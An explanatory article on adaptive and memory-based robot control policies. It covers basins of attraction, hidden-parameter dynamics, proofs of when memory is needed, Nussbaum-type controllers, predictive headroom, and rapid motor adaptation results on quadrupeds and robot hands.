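# Adaptive and Memory-Based Policies: Recovery Under Dynamics Not Seen in Training

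## What does it mean to recover under unseen dynamics?

A control policy is a function that maps a machine's observations to actions. In robotics it is now often a neural network, which engineers train in a physics simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) and then install on a real machine with its weights frozen. The real machine never quite matches the simulated one. The floor may be slicker, the load may be heavier, or a motor may be weak or dead. Some policies can cope with such differences without retraining because their inputs include a record of how the body has recently responded to commands, and their behaviour changes with that record. These policies are called adaptive, or memory-based.

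A four-legged robot is crossing a yard. Many times a second, its policy receives an observation (joint angles, body tilt and foot positions) and returns a target angle for each joint. A low-level controller turns the targets into torques, the body moves, and the next observation reflects the result. Engineers call this a closed loop because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. Someone shoves the robot from the side, then straps a crate to its back. Then a knee motor loses power, and the joint swings loose.

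The shove changes only the robot's state, meaning its position, posture and velocity. The crate changes the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, so the same torque at the hip now lifts the body less. The dead motor changes the dynamics again, abruptly and in mid-stride. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*. They cut the power to a rear knee of a 68 kg quadruped as it walked on flat ground, and the robot kept walking under a frozen policy.

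### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

We can call that a recovery only if we say what the robot returned to and how wide a range of mishaps it could have returned from. The definition of an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) covers both. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. One example is a ball in a valley. Another is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate, because the program still converges on the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. A satellite is not an optimizing system, since after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back,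 so the basin is no larger than the target set.

A walking robot settles into a repeating motion rather than a single configuration. Flint's definition allows for this because the target set may be a loop of states, such as a steady gait. The target set may also contain several gaits. In the simulations of Gravina and colleagues, a robot with a dead knee motor often switched to walking on three legs, while one with a dead hip motor kept using the injured leg. Both count as recoveries if the target set is "upright and moving at the commanded speed".

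Changing the target set can change whether a robot counts as having recovered. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, loaded a 12 kg quadruped with increasing weights and switched off the part of its controller that adapts. Above 8 kg the robot rarely fell, but it didn't move forward either, so it recovered only if the target is standing rather than walking. The definition should also include a time limit, which Flint suggests as a possible refinement. In the simulated tests on the 68 kg robot, the limit was 20 seconds after the fault.

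Flint applies the definition to the whole system, policy and environment together, without singling out a part that does the optimizing. One reason is that many optimizing systems have no such part. A tree regrows after someone cuts it at the trunk, but it doesn't divide into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. In another of Flint's examples, a robot is placed in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The ball now reaches the bottom even if someone builds a barrier across the slope, so the joint system withstands more kinds of perturbation than the valley alone. It is also fragile in new ways, since one flipped bit in the robot's memory may disable it.

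This joint view suits the walking robot well because, if the basin belongs to the pair, we don't have to decide whether a dead motor is damage to the controller or a change in its environment. The owner sees a broken robot, but the motor is outside the frozen network, as the floor is. However, a wide basin may be due more to the body than to the policy. Broad feet and a low centre of mass would help almost any controller, so a comparison between two policies has to hold body and ground constant.

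The definition also doesn't depend on how the policy works internally. A table of fixed reflexes and a network that simulates the next second of motion before each step could, in principle, produce the same basin, and Flint's test would then give both the same result.

### From starting states to hidden parameters

The shove and the crate call for different treatment, and the standard notation makes the difference visible. A Markov decision process is a model with states s, actions a, a reward, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, add one more argument:

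T(s′ | s, a, θ)

θ stands for the hidden parameters, which are features of the dynamics that vary from one task to the next and that the policy is not given. Examples are the length of a bat, the amount of liquid in a cup, and the handling of an unfamiliar car. An agent that knew θ would face an ordinary decision process. This setup assumes that θ is drawn at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next, and that the agent knows when a new task has begun.

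A motor that dies in mid-stride breaks both assumptions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study of two-player tasks, uses a more general form in which the hidden parameter has a transition function of its own. For a single policy one can write

θ(t+1) ~ F( · | s(t), a(t), θ(t))

where F leaves θ unchanged in the fixed case and makes it jump when the motor fails.

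With θ included, the basin is the set of all pairs (s, θ) from which the policy brings the system into the target set within the time limit. A shove changes s and leaves θ the same, while adding the crate changes θ and barely changes s. A robot that recovers from a hard shove without the crate may fall after a light one while carrying it, so separate lists of survivable shoves and survivable loads would not describe the basin correctly.

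A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that it leaves out learning, which the reviewer considers essential to agency. On this view, an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The extension partly answers this objection, since a basin over pairs covers a class of universes, one for each θ. But it doesn't show whether the policy learned which universe it was in or succeeded without learning this.

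The same reviewer called the words "despite perturbations" redundant, since a system that is still inside its basin must still converge. That seems right, and it also applies to changes of dynamics. A motor failure moves the system from (s, θ) to (s, θ′), and the robot recovers if the new pair lies in the basin. For a policy with memory, the starting condition must also include the memory's contents, because at the moment of failure they hold evidence about the old θ. Such a policy might cope with a motor that is dead from the start of an episode but not with the same motor if it fails partway through.

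### Four senses of "unseen"

Whether a given θ counts as unseen depends on how the engineers trained the policy. Most of the policies here come from domain randomization, which means training in simulation with physical parameters drawn at random from set ranges. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm this way to push a puck. The simulator drew new values for 95 parameters on each attempt, including the mass of every link, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Training maximized the average return over all the draws, rather than the return in a single simulated world. After such training, "unseen dynamics" can mean four things.

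Dynamics can be unseen in the weak sense that they are **a new draw from the training ranges**. With 95 continuous parameters, no combination ever recurs, so every test is unseen in this sense. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) call success on such tests interpolation in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Even a dramatic change can belong in this category. In the simulated test by Gravina and colleagues, 1,024 robots each lost power in one randomly chosen joint, but this kind of failure had been seen in training, where random joints lost power at random moments, with the severity rising gradually to total loss.

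Dynamics can be unseen because a parameter falls outside its training range, but studies differ widely in how far outside they test. Kumar and colleagues trained with payloads of 0 to 6 kg and tested in simulation with payloads of 0 to 7 kg. They also widened the test ranges for friction, motor strength and three other quantities. If the simulator drew all six values uniformly and independently, at most about one test draw in ten would fall within all six training ranges, though most would fall only slightly outside. Packer and colleagues set a stricter test of extrapolation, drawing every parameter from intervals on either side of its training interval.

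Recovery can mean adapting to a kind of change that was absent from training. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on a large variety of randomly generated legged and wheeled robots, then cut the lower legs off a real quadruped. None of the training robots had that form. The quadruped stepped in place at first, but after seven or eight seconds it began to swing its thighs widely and move forward on the stumps.

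The same group locked the wheels of a wheeled quadruped while it was rolling, and the robot switched to a walking gait. When they released the wheels, it went back to rolling. They say the severed legs were absent from training, but they don't say the same about the locked wheels.

A mid-run change can also be any of the other three, because "mid-run" describes when the dynamics change and the other labels describe what they change to. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, similarly distinguish what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how much of it the agent can observe. Training can also include mid-run changes. During training, the simulator used by Kumar and colleagues had a 0.4% chance of redrawing the parameters at each step, which at 100 steps a second means new dynamics every two and a half seconds on average. The test raised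 the chance to 1%, or about one change a second.

Whether a change is a value out of range or a new kind of change depends on the simulator's parameters as much as on physics. The 68 kg robot's training included a dead motor. Kumar and colleagues trained their policy with motor strengths between 0.90 and 1.10 of normal, so a dead motor, with a strength of zero, would be far out of range. For a policy whose simulator had no setting for motor strength, it would be a new kind of change. A report that a robot survived a motor failure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the training included.

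### Memory, context and frozen weights

Domain randomization does not by itself make a policy adaptive. A memoryless policy, whose action depends only on the present observation, can go through the same training, but it has to find one way of acting that works tolerably across the whole range of dynamics. This usually makes it cautious. For example, a robot that must allow for ice at every step will walk carefully even on dry ground. Kumar and colleagues describe domain randomization as trading optimality for robustness.

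An adaptive policy has access to context: the history of observations, actions and sometimes rewards. Two designs are common. A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers, its recurrent state, and updates them at each step. Peng and colleagues describe this state as a summary of past states and actions, from which the policy can infer the dynamics. A context window gives the policy a fixed number of recent steps directly as input. Window lengths vary widely. Gravina and colleagues used three observations, which cover well under a tenth of a second of walking, and found that going from one observation to two brought most of the benefit. Kumar and colleagues used half a second. The network of Liu and colleagues combines the two designs and can receive information from about 18 seconds back.

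Memory may also outlast a fall. In the usage of Liu and colleagues, a trial is one attempt from a reset, and an episode is a series of trials through which the policy keeps its memory, so that a failure in one trial can inform the next. (Packer and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

All of this happens with the weights fixed. Let w be the weights, C the context and o the present observation. Learning by weight update replaces w with w − α∇L(w), a small step, scaled by α, that reduces some measure of error L on the new experience. In-context adaptation leaves w unchanged. The policy π(a | o, C) chooses the action a, and behaviour changes because C has changed. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that choosing an action takes a forward pass through the network, whereas updating the weights usually also takes a backward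 pass, which can require a lot of computation in a large network.

A cautious memoryless policy may also stay upright, so recovery alone is not evidence of in-context adaptation. Run and Ding propose a more direct check, which gives the policy the same observation with two different histories and tests whether its actions differ in the way those histories warrant and earn more reward as a result. A policy with memory doesn't necessarily do well on such a check. Packer and colleagues compared a recurrent method called RL² with plain reinforcement learning on randomized tasks and found that RL² was hard to train and did worse for the same training effort.

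This raises two questions. The first is whether in-context adaptation widens the basin only to somewhat heavier crates and slicker floors than a memoryless policy can survive, or also to kinds of change that no memoryless policy could handle. The second is whether a policy that adapts this way comes closer to running its own optimization process, one that compares candidate actions or plans by an objective the network represents. Flint's definition doesn't help with the second question, which is about what happens inside the network.

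## When does recovery require memory?

A system with a single state variable is enough to show when a memoryless policy can cope with hidden dynamics and when it can't. Let x be the system's position, measured from a target at x = 0. At each step the policy observes x and chooses a push u, and the system moves to

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

The hidden parameter b sets how far a push moves the system and in which direction. A weak motor has a small b, and a motor wired backwards has a negative b. A policy given b would choose u = −x/b and reach the target in one step.

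### Robust and adaptive policies

If b is positive, the direction to push is clear and only the strength is uncertain. The simplest memoryless policy is u = −k·x, where the gain k is a fixed positive number. Substituting this into the equation gives x(t+1) = (1 − k·b)·x(t), so x converges to zero whenever k·b lies between 0 and 2. If k·b is above 2, each push overshoots so much that x ends up on the other side of zero and further from it than before.

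If b can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 4, a policy with k = 0.4 keeps k·b between 0.04 and 1.6, so it recovers for every b in the range and from every starting point. But recovery is slow when b = 0.1, because x shrinks by only 4% a step and takes 113 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. Even the best fixed gain, about 0.49, shrinks x by only 4.9% a step in the worst case, and at k = 0.5 a system with b = 4 would swing from side to side forever. With a wider range of positive b, the best fixed gain would be slower still, but some small enough k would always work.

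A policy with memory can reach zero in two steps. After any first push u(0), it can compute b = (x(1) − x(0))/u(0) and then choose u(1) = −x(1)/b. Control engineers call the fixed-gain policy robust and the one that adjusts to b adaptive. The robust policy compromises on speed in the same way as a legged robot that walks carefully because any step could land on ice.

Both policies recover from every pair (x, b) in the range if given unlimited time, but their results differ under a deadline. If x has to fall to a tenth of its starting value within 20 steps, the policy with k = 0.4 fails for every b below about 0.27.

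### An unknown sign

Now let b be either +1 or −1. The policy u = −x takes x to zero in one step when b = +1, but doubles x at every step when b = −1. No continuous memoryless policy can handle both values of b.

To prove this, suppose that a policy u = π(x) brings x to zero from every starting point under both values of b. Then π(x) can be zero only at x = 0. If π(3) were zero, for example, a system that started at 3 would stay there whatever the value of b. Because π is continuous, it cannot change sign without passing through zero, so it is either positive for all positive x or negative for all positive x.

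If π is positive and b = +1, each push moves x further up, away from the target. The same happens if π is negative and b = −1, because the two minus signs cancel. x also can't level off at a finite value L, because the pushes would have to shrink to zero as x approached L, and continuity would then make π(L) zero. So for one of the two values of b, x grows without limit from every positive starting point. Training can't remove this failure, because standard neural networks compute continuous functions and the proof covers all of them.

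A policy with memory can solve the problem in two steps. It first probes with a small push, u = 0.1·x. From x = 1, the system moves to 1.1 if b = +1 and to 0.9 if b = −1. The policy computes b from this change, then applies u = −x/b to reach zero. It is never more than 10% further from the target than it was at the start, and it recovers from a set of pairs (x, b) that no single continuous memoryless policy can fully handle.

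The probe has to be larger than whatever else is moving the system. If a disturbance pushes x up by 0.3 during the probe, x rises whether b is positive or negative, and the policy estimates that b is positive. If b is actually −1, the policy's next push moves x the wrong way. That push is larger than the probe, so if the policy is still estimating b, it can detect the true sign and recover one step late.

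A later flip of b tests the same provision. Suppose b changes from +1 to −1 while the system is at rest at zero. The policy isn't pushing, so it has no evidence of the change. Something then knocks x to 1. The policy still has b = +1 in memory, so it pushes by −1, which sends x to 2. If it recomputes b after every push, it now gets (2 − 1)/(−1) = −1, pushes by 2, and returns x to zero. If it computed b only once, x goes to 4, 8, 16 and so on.

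Even the policy that keeps recomputing its estimate of b can't recover while b flips at every step. Its estimate is always one step out of date, so x doubles each time. The policy brings x to zero only once b has stayed the same for two steps in a row.

### Two memoryless escapes

The proof assumes that π is continuous and involves no chance. Dropping either assumption lets a memoryless policy succeed.

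A discontinuous policy can divide the distances from the target into doubling bands (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on in both directions) and alternate between u = x and u = −x from one band to the next. Suppose it uses u = x between 1 and 2, and the system starts at 1.5. If b = −1, the first push moves x to zero. If b = +1, the first push doubles x to 3, which is in the next band, where the policy uses u = −x and moves x to zero. The system reaches zero in at most two pushes from any start, so this policy is as fast as the one that probes. Position acts as its memory, because a wrong push always moves the system to a band where the policy pushes the other way.

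The trick works only if b is exactly +1 or −1. If b is +0.5 or −0.5, a wrong push multiplies x by 1.5 and a right one halves it. Halving drops x into the band below, where the policy's pushes are wrong again, so x moves between the two bands forever. The probing policy handles this case unchanged. The trick also fails if x moves continuously, since x can't jump over the boundary between two bands. It rises when below the boundary and falls when above it, so it stays there.

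A policy can also recover by acting randomly. At each step, it flips a fair coin to choose between u = x and u = −x. Under either sign of b, x goes to zero with probability one half and otherwise doubles, so the policy succeeds with probability one, after two steps on average. This holds even if b changes sign at every step.

However, the expected peak of x is infinite. The peak is 2ʲ times the starting distance with probability 1/2ʲ⁺¹, so each j from zero upwards adds one half to the expected value. If the machine breaks once x exceeds eight times its starting value, it breaks in one run in sixteen.

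### Nussbaum's controller

In the early 1980s, control theorists studied continuous-time systems in which the sign of the control's effect is unknown. Their simplest system is dx/dt = a·x + b·u, where a and b are unknown and b is not zero. If a is positive, any nonzero x grows without bound when u is zero.

A. S. Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth controller with a single remembered number could stabilize every such system. Roger Nussbaum refuted the conjecture in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). Nikitin, Ilchmann and Prätzel-Wolters report in *Multiparameter, polynomial adaptive tracking for minimum phase systems* (1992) that Nussbaum found smooth functions that work, but also proved that no such controller built from polynomials or ratios of polynomials could do this. They add that polynomials are enough if the controller may remember several numbers.

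In the version that Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, present, the controller is

u = N(k)·x, with dk/dt = x² and N(k) = k²·cos k

The remembered number k is the squared distance from the target, summed over time, so it can only grow. As it grows, N(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. While the controller pushes the wrong way, x is large, k rises quickly, and N(k) soon changes sign. Once the controller pushes the right way and hard enough, x falls to zero, k stops rising, and N(k) stays fixed.

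The proof that this always works is short. Multiplying the equation for dx/dt by 2x and integrating gives

x(t)² = x(0)² + 2a·(k(t) − k(0)) + 2b·∫N(κ)dκ

where the integral runs from k(0) to k(t). The average of N over that interval swings without limit in both directions as k(t) grows. If k grew forever, the right-hand side would at some point become negative, whichever sign b has, and a square can't be negative. So k stays bounded. The total squared distance is then finite, and x tends to zero.

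This controller never identifies b. The probing policy stores evidence about the hidden parameter, whereas k records only how much error has accumulated. A controller can therefore use memory to recover without identifying the dynamics. Berger and colleagues call such methods "non-identifier-based" adaptive control.

The method can produce very large outputs and can become unstable. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) simulated a related controller that searches through gains of both signs. Starting from x = 1, the output peaked at 300,000 before settling. They also ran a Nussbaum-type controller with a small, rapid oscillation added to its sensor reading. The measured distance never settled at zero, so k kept rising and the system became unstable.

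Their remedy was to assume limits on the unknown parameters. A finite list of gains then covers all the possible systems, and the controller moves down the list whenever the output fails to shrink fast enough. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) found another partial remedy, which is to have k accumulate x instead of x². Positive and negative errors then cancel, and small oscillating disturbances don't set off the sudden bursts that they do when k accumulates x².

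A change in the sign of b during use is also a problem, because k never decreases. After b flips, the controller pushes the wrong way with the large gain it has reached, until k grows to the next value at which the gain changes sign. *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes poor performance in this case as well known.

### Many possible worlds

A robot has many hidden parameters, and one observation of its joints rarely reveals them. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), a study of recurrent policies, notes that a memoryless policy is suboptimal in general when a single observation doesn't determine the true state. Both failures above are examples of this, the slow recovery when b is positive and the runaway when its sign is unknown.

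Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, bound how much total reward a policy loses over H steps compared with a policy built for the real world. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one of which is the real one. For a finite set of worlds, the loss of the best policy with memory grows at most roughly as √H, so its loss per step shrinks towards zero. If every pair of worlds differs by a clear margin in at least one situation, the loss grows only as a power of log H. They argue that without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H.

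Their proof for clearly different worlds uses a larger version of the probing policy. This policy visits situations where the candidate worlds behave differently, eliminates the candidates that don't fit the observations, and then follows the best policy for the remaining world.

Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to robots. The real world must belong to the training set, so the bounds don't cover hidden parameters outside the training range. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, so no probe can do permanent damage. Chen and colleagues show that without this second condition, even the best policy with memory can lose in proportion to H. A robot that can test a ledge only by stepping on it may not meet the condition.

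### Predictive headroom

These are worst cases, and a particular simulator may be much easier. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose measuring how much there is for memory to add. Their measure, predictive headroom, is a conditional mutual information:

headroom = I(θ; s′ | s, a)

This headroom is the average improvement in the best possible prediction of the next state s′ when a predictor that has the state s and action a is also given the hidden parameters θ. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin flip provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the scalar example, if b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the first probe has a headroom of 0.69 nats because the next position depends entirely on the sign. If u = 0, the headroom is zero.

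Headroom can be low because θ makes little difference in the states the agent visits, or because those states already reveal θ. To distinguish these causes, Smirnov and colleagues calculated three averages in each of three simulated environments. The first measures how much the dynamics differ across values of θ at a fixed set of states and actions. The second measures this at the states and actions the agent visited, without accounting for what reaching them reveals about θ. The third does account for this, and is the headroom.

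In Wind, a hidden wind blows the agent across a small grid. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point whose position and velocity are visible.

| Environment | Fixed states (nats) | Visited states, evidence about θ ignored (nats) | Headroom at visited states (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
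| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Wind and Resistance end up with similar headroom for different reasons. In Resistance, the failure rate has little effect on any single step. The wind has a large effect, but an agent that has drifted to the east side of the grid is probably in a west wind, so its position indicates the wind's direction. Some of the fall in Wind also comes from time spent against walls, which block the drift.

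Resets confirm that the state contained this evidence. In Wind, moving the agent to a random position every ten steps while keeping the same wind raised headroom from 0.078 to 0.411 nats. Resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723, although part of the rise may come from resets changing which states the agent visits. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting position alone raised it only to 0.143, because the velocity still showed which way the corner was pulling.

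The scalar system has the same property. The proof that continuous memoryless policies fail requires them to recover from every starting point. If every run starts at x = 1, a continuous memoryless policy can succeed by setting π(1) = 0.1, π(1.1) = −1.1 and π(0.9) = 0.9, because the position after the first push reveals the sign of b. The policy must be zero somewhere between 1 and 1.1, but no run lands there. Testing in a simulator that starts every run from the same state can therefore miss a need for memory that appears once the starting states vary.

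Smirnov and colleagues moved their agents with uniformly random actions, measured prediction only one step ahead, and trained no policies. A trained policy would visit different states, so its headroom could be higher or lower. Information that improves prediction can also be unnecessary for recovery. When b lies between 0.1 and 4, knowing b greatly improves a prediction of the next position, yet the fixed gain of 0.4 recovers without it.

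The reverse can happen when an adaptive policy collects the data, because its actions depend on what it has inferred. Suppose the probing policy runs for 100 steps from varied starting points, with b equal to +1 or −1. Only the first step has headroom. At the second step, the direction of the push already reveals b, and after that the system stays at zero. The average headroom is therefore only about 0.007 nats per step, even though no continuous memoryless policy can solve the task.

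## How does rapid motor adaptation work?

The policy that probes for the sign of b estimates a hidden parameter and then acts on the estimate. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) uses a separate neural network for each step and trains both in a simulator, where the true hidden parameters are available.

*Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) had already divided control in this way. Its "universal policy" takes the state and the true physical parameters as inputs and is trained with reinforcement learning across many simulated worlds. A second network estimates the parameters from the last three time steps, and its estimate replaces the true values when the policy is used.

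At first, the universal policy did much worse with the estimator's parameters than with the true ones. The estimator had trained only on motion the policy produced with the true parameters, so its data included none of the motion that follows a wrong estimate. One error led to an odd action, which produced unfamiliar data and a worse estimate. To fix this, Yu and colleagues ran the policy on the estimator's output, labelled the resulting motion with the true parameters, and retrained the estimator. After a few rounds, the policy did nearly as well with the estimates as with the true parameters on four simulated tasks.

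Outside the training range, the true parameters aren't always the most useful input. In a task that involved swinging up a pole hinged to a cart, the universal policy did better with the estimator than with the true parameters when poles were up to 1.4 m long, compared with 0.8 m in training, and had heavier weights on the end. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimate may have changed over time, switching the policy between behaviours it already had.

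### Training with privileged information

RMA is a form of teacher-student training. A teacher policy learns the task using privileged information, which is available in the simulator but not on the real machine. A student then learns to imitate the teacher using the inputs available on the machine. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes an early use in self-driving, where the teacher received the true state of the road scene and the student received camera images. In RMA, the privileged information is the hidden parameters, which the student must infer from the history.

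For their 12 kg quadruped, Kumar and colleagues describe each simulated environment with a vector e of 17 numbers. Three give the mass and position of the payload, twelve give the strengths of the motors, and the other two give the friction and the height of the ground underfoot. A small network, the encoder μ, compresses these into eight numbers called the extrinsics. The base policy π receives the extrinsics along with the robot's current state x and its previous action:

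z = μ(e), a(t) = π(x(t), a(t−1), z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the base policy together. The reward increases with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and decreases with wasted effort, jerky motion and hard footfalls. These penalties start small because, if they began at full strength, the robot would learn to stay where it is. Since the same reward trains the encoder, it learns to put information in z that helps the policy choose its actions. This phase took about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor and covered 1.2 billion steps, equivalent to 139 days of walking.

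The real robot can't measure e, so a second phase trains the adaptation module φ to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ(t) = φ(x(t−50), a(t−50), …, x(t−1), a(t−1))

The module can estimate the extrinsics from the history because a joint's response to a command depends on the load, the motor and the ground. Regression trains it to reduce the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖² between its estimate ẑ and the correct extrinsics z. As in the earlier work by Yu and colleagues, the data come from a robot whose policy uses the module's own estimates as it walks, starting with the random output of an untrained network. The data therefore include many stumbles, paired with the correct extrinsics. This training phase took three hours.

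On the robot, the base policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module 10 times a second, and the base policy uses the module's latest estimate. This suits a small onboard computer, and it works because payloads and floors usually change more slowly than the robot's posture. But the estimate lags behind sudden changes. When a crate lands on the robot's back, the next estimate can be a tenth of a second away, and it will be based mostly on data from before the crate landed. The old data take half a second to leave the module's input window, and until then the base policy has to keep the robot upright with an outdated estimate.

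Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that maps the history directly to actions. It produced an unnatural gait, performed poorly in simulation, and could run only 10 times a second on the robot.

### Amortized inference

Engineers traditionally treat the estimation of physical parameters, or system identification, as an optimization problem. Given a recorded history and a simulator f, they search for the parameters that best reproduce the recording:

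θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ ‖s(i+1) − f(s(i), a(i), θ)‖²

A search for the answer has to start again for each new history. The alternative is to generate many histories with known answers and train a network to predict the answer from the history. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later estimate takes only a forward pass. Kumar and colleagues offer amortization as one reason why their module works. This does not settle whether the network still performs some optimization internally.

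Amortized inference has two weaknesses that matter here. A search that finds no good fit leaves a large error as a warning, whereas a trained network returns an answer for any history, including one unlike anything in its training. Also, the estimate that minimizes expected squared error is an average:

φ*(h) = E[z | h]

If the history h fits an icy floor and a dry floor equally well, the ideal module returns the midpoint of their extrinsics, which may suit neither floor.

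### Results in simulation

The full ranges for the simulated test were as follows.

| Quantity | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Payload (kg) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 |
| Shift in centre of mass (cm) | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| Motor strength (normal = 1) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Joint controller, position gain | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |
| Joint controller, damping gain | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
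| Chance of new values at each step | 0.4% | 1% |

Kumar and colleagues trained each kind of policy three times and ran each result for 1,000 episodes of up to ten seconds.

| Policy | Success | Time before a fall (share of episode) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: base policy with true extrinsics | 76.2% | 0.86 | 1.35 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| Robust policy, trained without extrinsics | 62.4% | 0.80 | 1.13 |
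| Module that estimates physical parameters | 56.5% | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| Base policy without the module | 52.1% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Extrinsics found by trial in the test environment | 41.7% | 0.65 | 0.95 |

RMA closes about 80% of the gap between the robust policy and the expert. But the expert still fails in almost a quarter of the episodes, so better estimates of the extrinsics could have raised RMA's success rate by less than three percentage points. Most of the failures must have other causes, such as limits of the base policy or of the robot's body. The expert also isn't given the two controller gains, because e leaves them out.

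Without the adaptation module, the base policy does worse than the robust policy because it learned to rely on the extrinsics, which are now missing. Comparing RMA with and without the module therefore overstates the benefit of adaptation. The robust policy, which receives only the current state and its own last action, is the fairer baseline.

Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, made that comparison further outside the training range. They trained a four-fingered robot hand to spin cylinders on its fingertips, then tested it with wider physical ranges and with cubes and spheres in place of a fifth of the objects. On the training distribution, RMA scored 222 for rotation and the robust policy scored 176. On the wider distribution, they scored 161 and 141, so RMA's lead shrank from 46 points to 20.

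A later quadcopter controller based on this method seems to adapt much further beyond its training conditions. It also estimates a hidden code from recent sensor readings and actions. Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2024) report in *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* that the controller adapted in simulation across a range up to 16 times broader than its training set, and that it flew real quadcopters whose masses differed by a factor of 3.7.

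### Extrinsics or physical parameters?

In the quadruped test, the module that estimated the 17 physical parameters did worse than the robust policy, which estimated nothing. One explanation is that different combinations of parameter values can have the same effect. On a level, frictionless track, a motor at 90% strength accelerates a 9 kg load exactly as a full-strength motor accelerates a 10 kg load. No network could distinguish the two from the motion alone, but one trained to predict strength and mass would still be penalized for confusing them. An encoder trained on reward can give both cases the same code if they require the same action. Kumar and colleagues add that the extrinsics need only lead to the right action and don't have to be physically correct.

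The robot hand gave a similar result, with 174 for physical parameters against 222 for extrinsics. However, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* that both kinds of estimate brought a simulated quadruped close to the performance of a policy given the true values. They varied how far the joints could move and how much the trunk weighed. These changes affect the motion in distinct ways, so the parameters may have been easier to tell apart than the 17 in the earlier study. The comparison is also partial, because both versions estimated the trunk's mass as a physical quantity and differed only in how they represented the joints.

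Li and colleagues chose physical estimates for their real robot because engineers can check them during a run. The estimates settled within 0.4 seconds of a change. In ten trials per condition, the robot succeeded five times with a 5 kg payload and eight times with the joints of one front leg limited to 30% of their normal range. With a fixed description of an unaltered robot, the same policy never succeeded with the payload and succeeded twice with the limited leg. When the joints were limited to 10% of their range, adaptation raised the number of successes from zero to three.

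Several other recent systems also estimate physical quantities such as payload mass or friction. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reviews them but estimates only the net force on the robot, without identifying the load that causes it.

### Tests on the quadruped

On the physical robot, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with the manufacturer's controller and with the base policy without the adaptation module. They left out the other methods, including the robust policy, to avoid damaging the hardware. Most indoor tests had five trials, or two if a method failed badly. Even when a method succeeds in all five trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to 48%.

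With RMA, the robot had a high success rate carrying up to 12 kg, which equals its own weight and is twice the heaviest payload in training. With the manufacturer's controller, it began to sag at 8 kg. Using RMA, it made a 15 cm step down in 80% of trials, crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90%, and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%, although it had not trained on stairs. The 90% and 70% figures must each come from more than five runs, since five runs can only give multiples of 20%.

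The robust policy wasn't tested in these trials, so they can't show how much of the success came from adaptation. Qi and colleagues did test both policies on the real hand, where RMA rotated heavy objects by an average of 24 radians and the robust policy by 10.

Kumar and colleagues also traced the estimate through one crossing of the oily sheet. About two seconds in, the feet began to slip and the gait lost its rhythm. The first and fifth of the eight estimated extrinsics then changed. The gait returned to roughly its earlier period, with somewhat higher knee torque, but the two extrinsics stayed at their new values while the robot was on the oil. In another run, someone threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back. The body dipped and rose again, while the second and seventh extrinsics jumped to new values and stayed there.

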